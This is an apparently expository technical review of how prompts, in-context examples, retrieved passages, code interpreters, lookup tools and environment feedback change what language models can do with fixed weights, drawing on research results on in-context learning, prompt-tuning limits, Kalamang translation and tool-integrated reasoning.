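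A sound checker can also receive the wrong material. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that was right in all 42 of its test cases but failed in use because the language model being tested had split the problem into the wrong parts. In another case the checker never saw the final answer, and in a third the model being tested had set the condition to check. The paper also notes that common checks confirm proposed answers without showing that they are the only ones. For example, substituting x = 3 into x² = 9 confirms that it is a solution but does not reveal that x = −3 is another.

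## Text placed in the context by people and documents

Voting, sharpening and outside checks work on answers that a model gives to a fixed prompt. People more often change the prompt by adding an instruction, some worked examples, a hint or a passage from a document. This text can supply a fact that the weights lack, bring out a skill the model already has, or describe a procedure it has never carried out. There is good evidence that text can supply facts and bring out skills, but it is much less certain that text can teach a new procedure.

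### Examples as evidence about the task

In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Without the two examples, "born" or "a" would be just as natural a continuation.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a training document usually keeps to one pattern, which they call a concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the rest of a document, a model has to infer its concept from the beginning, and it does the same with a prompt:

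p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts. Examples change the last factor. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds of a concept by the ratio of the example's probability under that concept to its probability under the alternatives. Suppose a task starts with a probability of 1%, and every example favours it by 5 to 1.

| Examples read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
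|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the task | 1% | 4.8% | 20% | 56% | 86% | 97% |

A task that starts with a probability of one in a million needs 11 such examples to reach 98%. A probability of exactly zero stays at zero, as a success rate of zero does in idealised reward training. Picking out a known task takes little text even when there are very many tasks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an upper bound of log(N)/τ on the error, where N is the number of tasks in the mixture and τ is the length of the context. A million tasks therefore require only twice as much text as a thousand to reach the same bound.

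An instruction such as "translate into French" is evidence of the same kind, and usually stronger than a single example. A human hint can also work this way. Suppose a model finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts, because it tries the right approach once in 500 and then succeeds half the time. A hint that names the approach would raise its success rate to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the Olympiad problems are consistent with this, since it could solve the two problems without hints when it had more computation.

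The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly and that the task is among the concepts in it. It also requires the examples to distinguish the task from every other concept by more than the disturbance caused by the prompt's format, which is odd because biographies do not normally jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type, on synthetic documents built from hidden concepts, and found in-context learning in both.

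The theory does not cover some of the results. Larger networks learned better from examples even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones. The order of the examples affected accuracy, and in some settings a prompt without examples worked better than one with a few.

The order of examples should make no difference to an ideal Bayesian learner that treats them as interchangeable. Such a learner must also have the martingale property. If it now gives heads a probability of 70%, its forecasts after further flips drawn from its own predictions must still average 70%. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on extracting expert judgements from language models, cites evidence that these models violate this property, so Bayesian inference is at best an approximate description of what they do. It also helps little in predicting whether a prompt will work, because nobody knows what prior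 probability a large model's training has given to a particular task.

### Tasks that training did not cover

Researchers can control the prior by using coin flips as data. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, with each sequence generated by a coin with its own random bias. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2).

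Suppose a user wants the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of three tails, the ideal prediction for heads is 20%, but a head on the next flip would raise it to 33%. After a prompt of 1,000 flips with 200 heads, one more head hardly changes the prediction. This works even if the exact bias never came up in training, because it lies within the range that training covered.

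Now suppose each sequence comes from one of two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%. The best predictor keeps both possibilities open and settles on one after a few flips. No prompt can prepare the network for this, since flips in the prompt only make it more certain of a single bias. Genewein and colleagues confirmed this limitation in experiments and found that changing the weights could overcome it.

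They also tested soft prompts, which are vectors of arbitrary numbers that enter the network in place of token representations. Gradient descent finds these vectors, and users can't type them as text. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors did better than any of the 64 possible sequences of six flips. Soft prompts even made untrained networks predict well, but they did not solve the two-coin task.

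It is harder to judge what counts as covered outside such experiments. The survey on in-context learning reports work in which transformers imitated the Bayesian predictor and also handled classes of functions absent from their training. A network may have learned a general way of fitting functions to examples, which can also work for functions it wasn't trained on.

### How far a prompt can steer

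Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, call an output reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it. They took fragments of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a fragment, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. When the chosen token was the one that really came next, they succeeded for over 97% of 5,000 fragments. For the 75 tokens that a model ranked most likely, the figure was at least 85%. For tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, it was 46% with the model Falcon-7b. Adding four or fewer tokens was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. The true shares of reachable tokens may be higher, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

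This is a great deal of control over a single token, but the search program knew the target in advance, so the experiment does not show that a prompt can make a model solve a problem whose answer the prompt's writer doesn't know. The number of possible prompts also limits control over longer outputs. If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt gives exactly one output. With Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most one in 10^433 of the possible 100-token texts.

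Other limits come from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. At each position, an attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens. Bhargava and colleagues prove that k added tokens cannot steer a single attention layer to a desired output if the rest of the text pushes the output too strongly in other directions. The amount of push that the added tokens can overcome grows in proportion to k.

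Length does not remove the limit described by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. They studied prefix-tuning, which trains vectors that stand in front of the text at every layer of a fixed model. An ordinary prompt is a special case, so limits on prefixes apply to it too. If a one-vector prefix takes a share a of the attention at some position, the head's output there changes from t to

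a·v + (1 − a)·t,

where v is a vector that does not depend on the text. If two words had 60% and 40% of the attention and the prefix takes half of it, they are left with 30% and 20%. The ratio between them stays the same, whereas training the weights can reverse it.

Petrov and colleagues then tested the practical consequences in very small transformers. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training only a prefix gave 0%. Another network had learned four tasks, but its input didn't indicate which one the user wanted, so it scored about 25% on each. Adding a prefix selected one of these known skills and raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

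A deeper network trained on the same four tasks could combine two of them. With a prefix, it sorted the digits and added one to each with 93% accuracy, although it had never been trained on the two steps together. It scored 1% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred. In a smaller network, a weight update with as many trainable parameters as the prefix reached 92% on that task, so the prefix did not fail for lack of trainable parameters.

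The proof holds attention fixed only in the layer where the prefix enters. That layer's changed output can alter attention in the next layer, though Petrov and colleagues show that such changes are still more restricted than those from weight training. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix-tuning greatly changes attention patterns in real language models but still performs poorly, and concludes that fixed attention is not the reason. The sorting experiments are also toy problems, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge, and large models have learned far more skills that a prompt can combine.

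Petrov, Torr and Bibi themselves later proved, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, and that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the length of the text can approximate any function from sequences to sequences. These results are compatible with the earlier limits because they show only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Wang and Chauhan had already proved, in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), that some transformer can approximate any function in a broad class when it has the right soft prompt, but that for a given single layer there are datasets that no prompt of any length will make it memorise.

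Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that one attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. Their soft prompt, a set of freely chosen vectors, makes the layer imitate kernel regression, which predicts by averaging stored examples and counting nearby ones more heavily. Random weights contain no knowledge of the task, so the prompt has to contain all of it. The theorem is about how much such vectors can encode, and it offers little guidance on what a typed prompt can get a trained model to do. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* treats prompts as programs and proves that a fixed transformer can run them and combine simple ones into more complex ones. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) notes that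 researchers had not yet explored how well prompting approximates discrete functions.

A counting argument also limits what prompts made of real tokens can do. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign one-token answers to the ten possible one-token questions, but only ten one-token prompts. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers by prompts no longer than a fixed power of the answers' length. Deciding whether a prompt with a given accuracy exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

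Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt much shorter than the set of answers usually helps little, and that a much longer one tends to produce the same answer to all questions of equal length that end in the same token. They recommend making the prompt's length proportional to that of the set of answers. A prompt tuned on a set of examples works reliably on new cases only if the number of examples exceeds the prompt's length.

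### A language from a grammar book

Petrov and colleagues predicted that in-context learning would probably fail at translation into a language the model had never seen, even with many translated sentences in the prompt. Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues (2024), can be used to test this prediction on Kalamang, a recently documented language of Indonesian New Guinea. The benchmark supplies a 500-page grammar, a word list and translated sentences. Tanzer and colleagues reported that language models could learn to translate Kalamang from this material in the prompt.

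Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book helped a model translate in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They separated the book's translated examples from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model whose context window could hold the whole book. The table shows results on 100 test sentences. The chrF++ score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

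| Text in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's sentence pairs, reformatted | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
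| The same pairs, 400 others and the word list | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The scores contradict the prediction of failure, though even the highest are far below what a perfect translation would get. Most of the gain seems to come from vocabulary, since the word list alone more than doubled both scores. A program that replaced each word with its dictionary entry scored between 18 and 19, so Gemini added about ten points by combining the new words with its existing ability to form sentences.

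The explanations added little beyond this. The whole book did slightly worse than its examples alone for translation into English and 3.6 points better for translation into Kalamang, but a version of the examples with word-by-word glosses closed all but 0.7 points of the Kalamang gap. Given only the explanations, Gemini still did much better than with an empty prompt, probably because they mention many Kalamang words. Across prompts, scores correlated strongly with the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. This correlation doesn't rule out some use of the grammar, but Aycock and colleagues found no significant benefit from the explanations.

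Training a model on the same sentences gave similar results. NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English after training on the reformatted sentence pairs. With those pairs in its prompt, Gemini scored 26.6 into Kalamang and 33.1 into English.

Grammar might matter more in tasks that test it directly, such as labelling the parts of each Kalamang word with their meaning or grammatical function. Gemini labelled 40.1% of the parts correctly with the whole book in the prompt, 45.4% with the translated examples alone, and 46.1% with the examples plus a list of grammatical features. The last two scores differ by only a handful of word parts in a test of 97 sentences. The list also helped a little when Gemini had to tell real sentences from scrambled ones. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) used a similar but much shorter summary, which states,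 for instance, that verbs follow their objects, adjectives follow nouns and there are no articles.

The Kalamang results therefore show a model using new facts with a skill it already had, not learning a procedure from a written explanation. But unlike many later models, the 2024 models tested did not reason at length before answering, and a rule such as "the verb comes last" is easier to apply when a model can plan the sentence first. The experiment is weak evidence of how current models would do with the same book.

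### Retrieved passages and conflict with the weights

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. A retrieved passage can contain information that the weights lack, such as the lock code from the earlier example. The data-processing inequality then no longer limits the answer to what the weights contain.

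The model must still be able to find the relevant statement and copy it. It gets plenty of practice from ordinary documents, which often state a name or number and repeat it later. The prior probability of "use the value given above" can therefore be high even when the value itself is new.

Bayes' rule also shows why a passage is more likely to change a model's answer when it fills a gap in the model's knowledge than when it contradicts a firm belief. Suppose passages of a certain kind are right 95% of the time. If all codes are equally likely beforehand, a reader who sees a code in such a passage should give it a probability of 95%. But if there are only two candidate answers and the reader is already 99% sure of one, a passage supporting the other should raise that answer's probability from 1% to only 16%. This caution is sensible when the old belief is well founded, but it leads to mistakes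 when the belief is out of date, for instance when the document records a change that happened after training.

Petrov and colleagues cite experiments by Kossen and colleagues (2023) where in-context examples also could not overcome what models had learned in pretraining.

### Distraction and long contexts

Relevant text can also make a model's output worse. Aycock and colleagues repeated their experiment with Guarani, a South American language that Gemini could already translate to some extent. Gemini's score for translation into Guarani was 26.6 with no added text, 22.2 with a whole grammar book in the prompt, and 19.3 with only the book's explanations. For translation from Guarani into English, the explanations lowered the score from 41.3 to 34.5.

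A model can miss useful material when the context also contains a lot of less useful material. For translation into Kalamang, Aycock and colleagues also tried a prompt with five sentence pairs for each word of the test sentence, chosen for their similarity to it. These prompts averaged 800 tokens and scored 38.9, while the full 15,600-token set the pairs came from scored 26.6. Aycock and colleagues suggest that relevant examples become harder to find as the context grows.

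Length cannot be the whole explanation. For translation into English, the short and long prompts scored almost the same. For translation into Kalamang, adding either glosses or 400 more sentence pairs to the long prompt raised its score by about 7 points. The grammar book was many times longer than all the test sentences together, but it did not have the effect that Yu and colleagues predict for very long prompts. Gemini's score could hardly have tripled if it had given the same answer to every sentence of equal length.

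## Tools that compute or look things up

Someone has to choose the documents and examples in a prompt before the model starts to answer, but a model with tools can request more text while it works. It writes a short program or database query, and other software runs it and adds the result to the context without changing the weights. Tools help in two separate ways. A database can return a fact that the weights lack, and a program can carry out a calculation that the model would get wrong or have no room to write down.

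### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks for the product of 48,317 and 90,263, and the model has access to a Python interpreter.

1. The model samples tokens that form a call, in this case a line of Python that prints the product.
2. The harness, which is the software around the model, recognises the end of the call and pauses the sampling.
3. The interpreter runs the line in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer.
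4. The harness appends the output, 4361237371, to the context.
5. The model resumes from the longer context and either makes another call or writes its answer.

The ten digits in step 4 came from the tool call, not from the model's sampling. If the model had worked them out itself and got each digit right 90% of the time, the whole number would have been right only 35% of the time. With the call, it only had to write one correct line of code and copy the result.

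Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNETIR*, write turn k of this loop as

(r_k, c_k) = M(q + τ_{k−1}), f_k = T(c_k), τ_k = τ_{k−1} + (r_k, c_k, f_k),

where q is the question, M the model, T the tool, r_k the model's reasoning, c_k its call, f_k the tool's output and τ_k the trajectory so far. The plus sign joins pieces of text. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens it sampled and the tool's probabilities for its outputs. If the tool always gives the same output for the same call, its factors are all 1. The sandbox in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) also keeps variables from earlier calls, so a later program can build on earlier results.

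*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces the approach to Chen et al. (2023) and Gao et al. (2023), who had models write programs and left the calculation to an interpreter. ReAct (Yao et al., 2023) alternated reasoning with tool calls, and in Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) the model determined when and how to call a tool. Later systems wrote, ran, tested and revised whole programs, and more recently researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work with an interpreter.

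### Results that a model could only guess

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that tools enlarge what a model can produce. They define a model's support at a threshold ε as the set of responses with a probability of at least ε. Their theorem states that for some ε and some family of problems, a model's support with a tool strictly contains its support with text alone.

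To show that the tool adds something, they use a random oracle. This is an imaginary box that returns m random bits for every new query and repeats its earlier answer when a query comes up again. The task is to state the box's output for a given query. A model connected to the box can write the call and copy the result, while a text-only model has to guess all m bits. If both models write the rest of a correct response y* with the same probability, then

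q(y*) = p(y*) · 2^(−m),

where q is the text-only model's distribution and p is the distribution with the tool. For m = 20, a response that the model with the tool writes half the time would appear about once in two million attempts without it. Any ε between the two probabilities puts y* in one support and leaves it out of the other.

This part of the proof is sound, because a model cannot work out the box's output by reasoning, just as it could not work out the earlier lock code. Lin and Xu present the box as an idealised version of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. But SHA-256 is a published procedure, and a model that carried out every step correctly would get the right string without a tool. The proof therefore fits a database lookup better than the Python interpreter in their experiments, because the interpreter's results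 follow from the code it runs.

The theorem also requires that adding the tool remove no responses from the support, and the proof of this has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can always choose not to call it, so any response with a probability above zero keeps a probability above zero. But this doesn't show that a response above the threshold ε stays above it. Suppose ε is 1% and a text-only model writes a particular response 1.2% of the time. With a tool available, the model starts with a call in 30% of its attempts. If the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the response's probability falls to 0.84%, and it drops out of the support.

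The theorem would still fail without the truncation threshold, because the text-only model's exact support would already contain every finite text, including the lucky guess. A tool even makes some texts impossible. A text-only model can write a call followed by an invented result, but a harness that runs the call inserts the real result instead.

The theorem holds in a narrower form that counts only correct responses to questions about a random oracle. The text-only model's total probability of answering correctly is 2^(−m) on average over all possible oracles. For a typical oracle and a suitable ε, its support among correct responses is therefore empty, so the tool model's support trivially contains it. Tools help with such questions, but the proof does not establish whether having a tool makes a model worse at others.

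### Calculations too long to write out

Lin and Xu also argue that code can express a long computation in far fewer tokens than written-out reasoning. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. A model that wrote out each check in ten tokens would need 100 million tokens, and their experiments limited each response to 16,384.

Lin and Xu treat all responses that carry out the same algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is feasible within a budget of B tokens if at least one response that follows it has a probability above zero and fits in the budget, counting the prompt and the tool's output. Their theorem says that there is a single problem size at which the text-only model has strictly fewer feasible strategies, whatever the budget. But no single size is too large for every budget. The proof instead supports the claim that for any given budget, some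 problem size is too large to work through in words.

The input must also fit within the token budget. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of equations with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which Python can solve with one short command. But the matrix has a million entries, and putting them in the prompt would exceed most budgets before the model wrote anything. Using Python has an advantage when the data are in a file or can be generated from a short rule.

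A problem from their case studies fits that description. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, with a and b different, and fits in a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model turned the geometry into the equation

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π,

where x = a/(a + b). It then wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs by checking whether the left side minus π changed sign. The program printed 940. At 50 tokens per pair, the same search in words would have taken half a million tokens.

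A limit on one strategy still leaves other ways to reach the answer. The signs the program checks depend only on how m and n compare with 6 and whether m + n exceeds 12. Someone who notices this can count the 940 pairs in a few lines without a computer. Under the theorem, a strategy is also feasible even if the model would almost never produce it, so the theorem doesn't show how often a model will write the program it needs.

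### The model and the combined system

A tool adds outputs to the context that the model would rarely or never have sampled. The model's weights still give the same probabilities for any given context. If the random oracle is disconnected, the success rate for a 20-bit output drops back to about one in a million. The ability to state the output therefore belongs to the model and the oracle together. The model determines whether to call the oracle, writes the call and uses the result.

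Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, study recurrent models, which read text one token at a time and keep a fixed number of bits in memory. A model with B bits has at most 2^B internal states. If its tool also has a finite number of states, a slightly larger model could do the work of both, because its state can record both the original model's state and the tool's. For a tool with 1,024 states, the larger model needs about ten more bits. Such a tool may save effort, but the combined system is still a finite-state machine.

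With an unlimited tape and simple commands to read, write and move one cell at a time, a suitable recurrent model can carry out any computation that a computer can. Zubić and colleagues give an example, EQ_n, that needs at least 2^n internal states without a tool, which is more than a million for n = 20. With the tape, one small model handles every n because the tape holds the working memory.

These results also show why a tool's size alone is a poor measure of its power, since a tool that stores a single bit can add a great deal if an outside process set that bit by solving a very hard problem. Like the theorems on prompting, the results show only that suitable weights exist. They also don't apply directly to transformers, which reprocess a growing context as they generate text.

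*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests the division of labour in trained language models with a task whose prompt contains all the necessary information. A hidden function takes the exclusive-or of many terms, each the product of a few input bits. Its output is 1 if an odd number of the active terms equal 1. The model receives the first g terms and a set of inputs with their outputs, and must find the next term.

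Suppose the known terms are v₁v₂ and v₂v₃, the inputs are v₁ = 1, v₂ = 1 and v₃ = 0, and the output is 1. The known terms equal 1 and 0, which already accounts for the output, so the new term must equal 0. If the new term is also a product of two of these bits, it must include v₃. With 100 known terms, about half are active in any one example. A model that evaluates each active term correctly 99% of the time gets all fifty right in 61% of examples, and it must work through many examples.

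Koplow and colleagues found that accuracy on the next term collapsed as g grew, and that it did so at lower depths for small models than for frontier ones. When the models could write and run code, accuracy did not collapse in either group. The prompt contained the same information in both conditions, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. The models could describe the calculation but could not carry it out reliably in text.

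### Training Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter

Lin and Xu tested their claims with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a Python interpreter available, for three passes over 10,000 mathematics problems. They then sampled 256 responses per problem on two AIME competitions and on the 512 hardest Omni-MATH problems whose answers a program could grade reliably. Omni-MATH is a collection of Olympiad-level questions. The table gives pass@k in per cent.

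| Test | k | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH subset | 1 | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| Omni-MATH subset | 16 | 55.7 | 72.3 |
| Omni-MATH subset | 256 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at k = 256 come from two problems in one year and three in the other. The Omni-MATH result is stronger because 79 of the 512 problems (15.4%) entered the solvable set and only 9 (1.8%) left it. If the two systems were equally good, about as many problems would have left as entered. The text-only model may still be able to solve some of the 79 occasionally, since 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2%.

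The cause of the expansion is less clear. The model with Python had also gone through reinforcement learning, while Lin and Xu label the text-only curves as plain Qwen3-8B. They also trained a text-only model by reinforcement learning, but these curves do not include it. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the tool and the training.

In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter without further training and averaged its accuracy over 32 runs. It scored 62.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.9% on AIME 2025, nearly the same as the text-only scores in the table. Both experiments used a limit of about 16,000 tokens, but their sampling settings differed, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, it suggests that access to Python alone does little to improve this model's first-attempt accuracy, and that much of the 15-point gain depends on training.

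At 256 attempts, the tool itself probably matters more. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on text alone raised accuracy at small k, but the base model did better at large k. If that holds here, training without the interpreter would be unlikely to add 70 solvable problems. But their finding is disputed, and the token limit may have cut off some long text-only solutions. A clean test would take 256 samples from each of the four combinations of training and tool access.

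Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helped only with problems that can be solved by running an algorithm. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1, for abstract problems that computation can't solve, to 5, for direct applications of a textbook algorithm. The gain was largest on the problems with the highest ratings, but even on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts.

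That does not mean the interpreter supplied mathematical insight. The grading covered only final answers, and a program can help find an answer that it can't prove. In one case study, the model had to find the largest constant with a certain property for a family of polynomials. It conjectured √3 from a simple case, tested this quickly by using Python to compute the roots of several other polynomials, and then worked out an algebraic argument for √3.

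More frequent tool use did not bring further gains. In a separate training run, Lin and Xu rewarded the model for calling Python earlier. On AIME 2025, its first call moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, and it wrote 3.3 pieces of code per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy did not change measurably.

### Facts in a database instead of the weights

With lookup tools, the alternative to a call is to store the fact in the weights, which have a limited capacity. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, calculate the limit with a simple count. A model with P parameters of b bits each can take at most 2^(bP) different forms, and every possible set of facts needs a form of its own. For N people, with one value for each attribute,

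P ≥ (N / b) · Σ log₂ V,

where the sum runs over the attributes and V is the number of values an attribute can take.

Houliston and colleagues' test data give each invented person a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which comes to 31 bits per person. They cite evidence that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice, so a million people would require about 16 million parameters. Smaller models could learn the same number of facts when family members shared attributes, because facts that follow a pattern take less room.

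Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight layers that answers questions about people by querying a database. It identifies the requested attribute, writes the matching query, copies the person's name into it and copies the returned value into the answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes, not on the number of people in the database.

To see whether training finds such a solution, they trained very small transformers from scratch. Models without a database needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. With a database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. Below that point, the models with a database memorised their training facts instead of looking them up, and on a new database they did worse than a model that always gives the same answer.

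Training a model to look facts up also alters the rest of its output distribution far less than training the facts into its weights. Houliston and colleagues trained existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 to 50,000 facts, until each model recalled at least 95% of them. Storing the facts in the weights lowered scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, especially in small models. It also changed the models' token probabilities on unrelated prompts, and the change grew with the number of facts. Training the models to query a database caused almost no change in either measure and took fewer than 20 training steps once the dataset was large enough.

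Lookups make each answer slower, and Houliston and colleagues found tool training slightly unstable. The facts they used were also entries in a table, which are much easier to query than most written knowledge. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't easily inspect, verify or update a fact spread across billions of parameters, which is a practical reason to keep facts outside the weights.

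### Faulty calls and misleading results

Tool calls can also fail, and the failed calls stay in the context. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, its correct attempts contained an average of 2.0 faulty calls, while its incorrect attempts contained 14.6. The medians were 1 and 4, so a few attempts with many failures explain much of the difference. These figures alone don't show that faulty calls cause wrong answers, because harder problems are likely to produce more of both.

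Their intervention is better evidence. It leaves the weights fixed and adds three rules to the harness:

- When a call finally works, the harness deletes the failed versions and their error messages from the context.
- If the model can't repair a call within two further turns, the harness deletes the whole attempt and samples a new call from the point before the error.
- After two such restarts in a row, it tells the model to continue without the tool for a while.

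Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and on AIME 2025 from 51.9% to 60.9%. The average number of calls on AIME 2024 fell from 7.7 to 4.2. The larger Qwen3-14B gained 4 to 6 points on these tests. Because the rules also give the model fresh attempts, some of the gain may come from resampling rather than the cleaner context.

The harness can apply these rules because an error message is easy to recognise. But a program can also run without error and give a wrong result. In the polygon problem, a common Python mistake would make the loops stop at 99 instead of 100. The program would then print 930, and nothing in the output would show that it was wrong.

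Some models aren't good at using a particular tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an AIME problem on which access to Python led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a long, incorrect line of reasoning, and attributes this to the model's lack of practice with the tool. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking sometimes used Python only to confirm what it had already worked out.

Tools can change right answers to wrong ones even when they raise the average score. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-397B, a large model that can read images, 11,572 questions about pictures, both without tools and with web search, a page reader and Python. The table gives the results in per cent, with accuracy averaged over three runs.

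| Test | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Right without tools, wrong with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSVQA (science, in Chinese) | 64.9 | 66.6 | 11.2 |
| EXAMS-V (examination questions) | 66.0 | 68.9 | 13.3 |
| MSEarth-MCQ (Earth science) | 65.5 | 68.4 | 7.5 |
| VisualSimpleQA (short factual questions) | 55.2 | 65.6 | 9.0 |
| WikiVQABench (knowledge from Wikipedia) | 74.4 | 76.0 | 6.4 |
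| WorldVQA (knowledge of the world) | 36.3 | 36.3 | 7.3 |
| All questions | 57.8 | 60.1 | 9.7 |

Accuracy rose 2.3 points overall even though 9.7% of answers went from right to wrong, so about 12% went from wrong to right. The tools may not have caused all of these changes. A model that gets a question right half the time will go from right to wrong between two runs 25% of the time, with or without tools. A second run without tools would show how much of the 9.7% to expect from chance.

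Pan and colleagues found that when the model had tools, each stretch of reasoning was 60% to 90% shorter, depending on the test, and the total reasoning per question fell on five of the six tests. They suspect that the model relied too much on search results and too little on the picture. To counter this, they added an optional action that sends the picture and everything found so far back to the same model, with the tools switched off, to be re-examined. Accuracy rose on all six tests, to 64.7% overall.

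The second look explains only part of that gain. To use the action, the model must first write down what it knows, what is uncertain and what it plans to do next. When Pan and colleagues kept this step but returned a placeholder instead of a new analysis, accuracy on VisualSimpleQA rose from 65.6% to 71.0%, compared with 73.1% for the full method. On WorldVQA, the placeholder version gained 1.4 points and the full method 4.6.

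The model also needs to distinguish when to use a tool's result and when not to. *MemToC* (2026) tests this with 6,504 cases built from 542 factual questions. In each case, the tool's result conflicts with the model's memory and either one may be wrong, so a model that always uses the same source will fail some cases. Fine-tuning could improve the models' choices between the two sources, but it often made them less robust and worse at declining to answer.

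## Environment feedback and memory while the weights stay fixed

An environment reacts to what a model does, whereas many tools only answer a question. For example, a program fails a test, a website rejects a form, or a move in a game opens a door. If the model reads the reaction before it acts again, it can build on its previous attempts without any change to its weights. In principle, a few attempts informed by feedback can then replace a huge number made without it. How much this helps in practice depends on what the feedback contains, how well the model uses it and how much of the history the harness keeps.

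### Acting, observing and acting again

Suppose a model has to find a whole number between one and a million. Twenty blind guesses succeed 0.002% of the time. If the environment returns "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess, the model can always find the number within twenty guesses by choosing the middle of the remaining range each time. With this method, k guesses are enough to search 2^k − 1 numbers, which is 1,048,575 for k = 20.

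The answers help this much only because each guess can depend on the earlier answers. If the model had to choose all twenty guesses in advance, the answers would only narrow the number to one of 21 ranges, each about 48,000 numbers long if the guesses were evenly spaced. The content of the answers matters too. Finding the number takes about 20 bits of information, and a well-placed "higher" or "lower" supplies about one bit. A bare "right" or "wrong" supplies about 0.00002 bits on average, because a wrong guess rules out only one number in a million.

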